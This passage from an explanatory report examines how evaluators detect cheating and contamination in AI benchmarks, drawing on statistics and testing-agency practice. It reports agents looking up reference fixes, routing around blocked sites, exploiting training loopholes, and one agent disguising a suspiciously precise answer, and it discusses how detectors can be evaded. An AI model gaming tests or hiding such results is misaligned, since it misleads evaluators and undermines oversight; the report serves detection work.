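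To check the threshold, three security researchers judged whether 100 other repairs were substantially similar to the developers' versions. Every repair DiffBLEU flagged was one they considered similar, as were only 1.1% of the repairs it passed. But because the reviewers judged only similarity, this check doesn't show whether DiffBLEU can detect copying. If a bug has one natural fix, a model that works it out without copying will produce a repair that the reviewers would judge similar and DiffBLEU would flag. In Rajan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes wrote the real fix even when asked for a wrong one.

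The higher rates for agents also have two possible explanations. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole project helps a model recall the original repair, but it could equally help the model work out the repair that a developer would write. The near-zero rates on PatchBench favour the memory explanation, but PatchBench also differs in other ways. Its flaws are harder to find because they lie away from the point where the program crashes, and about 40% of the agents' repairs scored zero because they changed entirely different parts of the code.

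*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) also used a threshold of 0.75, for a related text-similarity score on ordinary prose, and found that every example above it was unambiguously memorised. Two people may well write the same one-line bug fix by chance, though they rarely write the same paragraph that way.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) looks for memorisation by having a model solve the same task several times in separate sessions. Its contamination score is

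0.5 × closeness to the reference + 0.3 × (1 − diversity) + 0.2 × (1 − variation in closeness)

where diversity is how much the attempts differ from each other. A model that has memorised a solution should reproduce it every time. But so should a model that finds an easy bug with only one sensible fix. Its attempts would all equal the reference, giving the maximum score of 1. The weights came from the researchers' reasoning and not from cases of known contamination.

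Low similarity doesn't prove that a model didn't copy, either. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions to refactoring and test-writing tasks with the reference solutions. Wholesale memorisation would have produced a cluster of near-identical solutions, but typical similarity was much lower. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could also rewrite a solution it had found.

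#### Details that nobody needs

The best evidence of copying comes from matching details that the task doesn't require, which serve the same purpose as matching wrong answers in an exam. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a repair to Django by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that matched the reference, including the explanatory comment. Any correct repair must change the program's behaviour in the same way, but the comment could be worded differently. DiffBLEU discards comments, so it would miss this match.

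In that case the transcript also showed the model finding the later fix in the project's history and reading it. This evidence matters because a model can reproduce even arbitrary details from memory. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified by giving models a task's ID number and a few facts about the problem, without access to the code. Every model could recall specific content from the fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks. Gui counts such recall as honest, so two identical patches could get opposite verdicts depending on whether the model remembered the fix or looked it up. Gui grades retrieval by where the agent looked, with later project history as the mildest case and a search of the whole disk as the most severe.

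Even a record of the agent reading similar code doesn't prove that it copied. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, treats reading a project's older history as ordinary debugging, even if the old code resembles the reference solution. Its reviewers called something a leak only if they had evidence that the material dated from after the task's starting point, concerned the same problem and influenced the submission.

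Researchers need tasks whose solutions a model can't have seen to measure how often a test based on similarity alone would falsely flag the model for copying. They could use bugs that developers fixed after the model's training ended, run the model without internet access, and count how many of its repairs still exceed the threshold. PatchBench's rates of 0% to 1.4% come closest to such a measurement, but the false-positive rate could be much higher for simple bugs with one obvious fix.

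## What does a statistical flag prove, and what should follow it?

A method's false-positive rate is the share of honest test-takers it flags. The share of its flags that are wrong can be much larger, because it also depends on how common cheating is.

Suppose that models game 50 of 1,000 runs, and that a method catches 80% of gamed runs with a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the gamed runs and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are right. With the same 80% detection rate, the share changes as follows:

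| Gamed runs per 1,000 | Correct flags at a 10% false-positive rate | Correct flags at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 45% |
| 50 | 30% | 81% |
| 200 | 67% | 95% |

Some kinds of cheating are rare. NIST reports that when CAISI searched its old evaluation transcripts for solutions that models had looked up online, it found three cases for GPT-5 on the 40 tasks of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, one for o3 and none for any other model. Flagging any of those other models for this kind of cheating would be a false positive.

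Odds make it easier to see what further evidence adds. Before the flag, the odds that a run is gamed are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The method is eight times as likely to flag a gamed run as an honest one, so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 19. If a second, independent check of the same strength also flagged the run, the odds would rise to 64 to 19, a probability of 77%. But two person-fit statistics calculated from the same answers are not independent, because one unexpected failure affects both. A log of what the model did is much closer to independent evidence.

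van der Linden and Lewis (2015), in *Bayesian Checks on Cheating on Tests*, propose reporting the odds of cheating instead of a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme from an honest person. The difficulty is that the odds require an estimate of how common cheating is, and agencies rarely have a good one.

The probability of cheating needed to justify acting on a flag depends on what the evaluator plans to do. *Application of Bayesian Decision Theory in Detecting Test Fraud* (2025) bases its decision rule on the probability of cheating. In the textbook version of such a rule, if acting against an honest test-taker does harm A and missing a cheat does harm B, acting is justified when that probability exceeds A / (A + B). If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed cheat, the threshold is 90%, so a flag that is right 30% of the time is far from enough. If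 the evaluator will only read a transcript, and missing a gamed run is four times as bad as reading an honest one, the threshold is 20% and the same flag is enough.

### Many comparisons

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models form 192 × 191 / 2 = 18,336 pairs. If an analyst tests every pair for copying at a threshold of 0.001, the test will flag about 18 pairs by chance, even if the statistical model is right and there was no copying. The earlier example of 34 matching answers out of 50 has a probability of about 1 in 17,000 for a pair without copying, so it would occur about once among these pairs.

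An analyst who wants at most a 5% chance of any false flag can divide 0.05 by the number of pairs, but the resulting threshold of about 1 in 370,000 makes real copying much harder to detect. The decision rules of Chen and colleagues are less strict because they limit the share of flags that are false. By that standard, 18 false flags would be tolerable among 1,000 flags but not among 40.

Neither correction helps if the expected number of matches is wrong. In the earlier example, shared training pushed about a third of honest pairs over the cutoff. Among 18,336 such pairs, that rate would produce about 6,000 false flags.

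### The Brown University exam

In spring 2026, an economics professor at Brown University gave a class of 86 a closed-book, take-home midterm. Students were on the honour system and had eleven hours for a test designed to take two. The average score was 96. The professor then announced a supervised final and said the midterm would not count unless the two sets of grades roughly matched. After that, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final. The 59 who finished had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but averaged 48.8 on the final. The professor concluded that at least 50 of the 86 had used AI without permission.

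Others blamed anxiety, a harder final, changes in who took the course, or regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Averages can't show which explanation is right, so Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, compared each student's two scores. If the final was harder or more stressful for everyone, students who did best on the midterm should still have done best on the final. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.59 in simulations of such classes but was only 0.06 in the real class. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100, and their standard deviation was 22.8 points, about twice as large as in the simulations.

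Topaz and Bahl also shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times. The middle 95% of the shuffles had correlations between −0.25 and 0.26, so the real pairing looked no different from a random one. With 59 students, this test would usually miss a weak link between the exams, but more than 90% of the time it would detect a link as strong as the innocent explanations predict.

This is good evidence that students' standing on the midterm didn't carry over to the final, but it doesn't show why. Either midterm answers that weren't the students' own work or a final that tested different knowledge could have this effect. When Topaz and Bahl simulated honest classes whose two exams measured unrelated skills, 41% had a correlation at least as low as the real one and changes at least as widely spread. They know of no public account that says the final covered different material, but that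 information comes from outside the scores.

The scores also can't identify who cheated. Topaz and Bahl fitted a model that blends two kinds of students, those whose scores are related and those whose scores are not. The best fit gave the unrelated kind a weight of 96.5%. In simulated classes with no unauthorised help, the average weight still ranged from 16% to 85% depending on the design, so the 96.5% can't be read as 57 cheaters out of 59. The model can also calculate each student's probability of being the unrelated kind, but these probabilities must average 96.5%, so nearly everyone would look suspicious. Topaz and Bahl decline to publish them, and conclude that the scores alone can't justify sanctions against any student.

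The papers themselves contained more specific evidence. Many proved one result with the same convoluted argument instead of the standard short one, and ChatGPT produced the convoluted one too when the professor gave it the question. The shared argument, like a copied comment in a program, is a detail that a correct answer doesn't need.

The professor voided the midterm for everyone and raised the final's weight to 80% of the grade. Topaz and Bahl don't judge whether this was good policy, but they point out that it acted on the exam as a whole rather than on individual students, and that the scores provide evidence at the exam level.

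### What testing agencies do after a flag

Testing agencies often have to make a decision about one person's score, but they can do so without deciding whether that person cheated. Under ACT's *Examinee Terms and Conditions*, which cover a major US college admissions test, a score review determines only whether a score is valid. ACT can cancel a score without proof of misconduct if it has substantial evidence that the score is invalid.

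ACT's *Conducting Individual Score Reviews* (2024) describes the steps. A review begins with a specific concern, such as a college's query about a surprising score or unusually similar answers at one test centre. Staff check the candidate's file and may run more statistics or ask a forensic expert to examine the test documents. If the evidence is insufficient, they close the case. Otherwise ACT explains some of its concerns in a letter and offers the candidate three options:

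- submit evidence, such as a school transcript, for a panel to consider alongside ACT's own
- take a free private retest
- cancel the score voluntarily

If the retest confirms the original score, that score stands. If it doesn't, ACT cancels the score and tells the colleges that received it, usually without giving the reason. Its standard letter lists possible innocent reasons, such as illness or a timing error at the test centre.

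This discretion may not protect the candidate. Colleges generally infer cheating from a cancelled score and may withdraw an offer of admission, according to *Handling ACT Individual Cheating Accusations* (2026), a fact sheet from FairTest, a US group critical of standardised testing. GMAC, which runs the GMAT business-school exam, by contrast states a reason for the cancellation on the score report, and usually allows seven days for an appeal.

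The standard of proof can be low. ETS's 2026–27 GRE policy requires substantial evidence to cancel a score, which it defines as enough to persuade a reasonable person. The policy describes this as lower than the usual standard in civil courts, where a claim must be more likely true than not. In principle, then, ETS could cancel a score that is more likely valid than invalid. The policy lists unusual answer patterns as a possible form of evidence and doesn't commit ETS to looking for a second kind.

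Candidates once had more protection in some ETS programmes. A 2017 ETS booklet for teacher-licensing candidates describes a two-stage review. If staff in the Office of Testing Integrity found substantial evidence, a panel of other ETS professionals considered the case, and a single dissenting member could end it. The panel gave little weight to character references, because they can't explain why two people's answers match.

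Under the current GRE policy, the Office of Testing Integrity makes the final decision and candidates can't appeal to ETS. A post on a tutor's blog, TOEFL Resources' *More on TOEFL and GRE Score Cancelations*, dates the end of appeals to November 2022. ETS still promises US candidates, but not those elsewhere, notice, a chance to respond and a choice of options, which may include a voucher for another test or independent arbitration.

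### Following up a flag on an AI model

An AI evaluator can also treat a result as invalid without deciding whether the model meant to cheat, as NIST's definition of evaluation cheating allows. But the evaluator can usually learn much more than an agency can about how the test-taker got its answers.

After a flag, the evaluator should read the agent's transcript, which records the commands it ran and the files it opened. If the transcript shows the agent opening the reference solution and copying it, the evaluator no longer needs a statistical argument. The agent's actions are better evidence than its written reasoning, which gave no sign of cheating in many of AISI's cases. The transcript may not reveal contamination, though, because a model can recall an answer without mentioning where it came from.

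The log can also help an evaluator distinguish cheating by a model from cheating built into the harness, the agent software that developers often supply themselves when they enter a benchmark. If the harness includes answers or hints for particular tasks, the model may use them without having looked for a shortcut, and whoever wrote the software is responsible. A high score doesn't even require a model to attempt the task: Dan and colleagues' scripted agent got full marks by printing "PASSED". An evaluator can run the same model in a harness without those answers or hints. If the suspicious passes disappear, the original harness probably caused them. If they remain, the evaluator can then check the model's own actions and look for leaks in the task files.

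**The evaluator can rerun the task in a sealed environment.** This resembles ACT's private retest, but the evaluator can repeat it many times, and the model doesn't remember earlier attempts unless the harness stores them. Cursor used this method to measure how much access to known fixes had raised scores. NIST describes another case, in which the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks it was using, and models' performance fell by about 15%.

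A single rerun can mislead, because when a run is investigated for its unusually high score, the next score will probably be lower even if nothing has changed. Running both the open and sealed versions several times removes this problem. The evaluator also has to check that the company hasn't updated the model between runs.

**Testing on new tasks** guards against contamination, which a sealed environment can't remove. But a lower score would be ambiguous in the same way as the Brown exam, because the new tasks could be harder or test different skills. Running other models on both sets of tasks helps. If most models lose 5 points and one loses 30, greater difficulty alone probably doesn't explain that model's drop, though its skills may suit the old tasks better.

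### Models that adapt to the detector

Perhaps the most serious objection to any detector is that a model trained or selected against it may stop triggering it without gaming less. Selection alone can cause this. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, 50 of which game their tests, and discards every version that a detector flags. If the detector flags 80% of the gaming versions and 10% of the others, 10 gaming and 45 non-gaming versions remain. The detector was useful, since the share that game has fallen from 50% to 18%. But if it always gives the same result for the same version, it will flag none of the remaining 55, and a developer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the gaming had stopped.

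Person-fit statistics are particularly vulnerable. In the invented benchmark described earlier, lz flagged Model A only because the model failed two easy tasks. Ordinary training that fixed those two failures would remove the flag but not the gaming, even if no one was trying to evade the detector.

The evidence that this happens in practice is mostly indirect. After Adams and colleagues removed the later project history from their coding tasks, they found agents looking for the solutions on GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, agents turned to web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site, though some of these attempts failed. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes during training, most hacks used the third. In both cases the models found new exploits, which is different from learning to hide an old one. But METR describes an agent that widened its margin of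 error to make a suspiciously precise answer look normal, which shows that a model can also disguise a result.

A related weakness is that detectors built to look for known exploits can miss new ones. Adams and colleagues found that AI judges were good at spotting specific kinds of hack, but noted that such judges catch only the kinds people already know about. NIST warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new methods.

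A sealed rerun is harder to evade because it removes the answers instead of looking for signs that the model used them. A model that relied on those answers will do worse on the rerun, however normal its original results looked, unless it finds a way around the seal. Evaluators can also keep some checks out of training and model selection. If a developer uses every available check to train or choose a model, a clean result from any of them becomes weaker evidence that the model is honest.

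### With and without transcripts

When an evaluator has the transcripts and time to read them, score statistics add little to the verdict on a particular run, but they can show that something needs investigating. Adams and colleagues began their review because their model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had jumped to about 64%, above much larger models on the leaderboard, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. Comparing scores can also point to contamination, which is often not visible in transcripts.

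When there are too many transcripts to read, even a weak statistic can save a lot of work. In the example at the start of this section, an evaluator who reads the 135 flagged transcripts will find 40 of the 50 gamed runs, compared with about 7 for one who reads 135 of the 1,000 transcripts at random.

In *Bayesian Selection Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detectors*, Fauss, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this problem in tests taken by people. They consider it risky to rely on automatic flags alone in high-stakes tests, because some flags will be false. Their system combines the results of several detectors, chooses a limited number of test-takers for experts to review, and learns from the experts' decisions. It doesn't need a large set of past cases, which wouldn't exist for a new way of cheating. A system that always picks the most suspicious cases learns little about the others,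 so the researchers compare policies that give different weights to catching cheats now and learning to catch more later.

They also point out that an agency that reviews only the people it flags can't directly measure how many cheats it misses. An AI evaluator can estimate this by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but the sample may have to be large. In the example, 10 of the 865 unflagged runs are gamed, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 29% of the time. Even if the sample contained none, up to about 3% of the unflagged runs, or 26, could plausibly be gamed. The estimate also assumes that a reader can always recognise gaming. Fauss and colleagues make the same assumption about their experts and call it probably their most controversial one.

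Statistics matter most to outsiders when a company withholds its transcripts and publishes only the results for each task. They may then be the only independent check, but they can't separate gaming from uneven skills, shared training or a faulty test. NIST suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts at least publish their settings and how they looked for cheating. An outsider who finds a suspicious pattern can use that information to judge whether the company's review would have caught the likely exploits, and can ask for a sealed rerun of the tasks in question.
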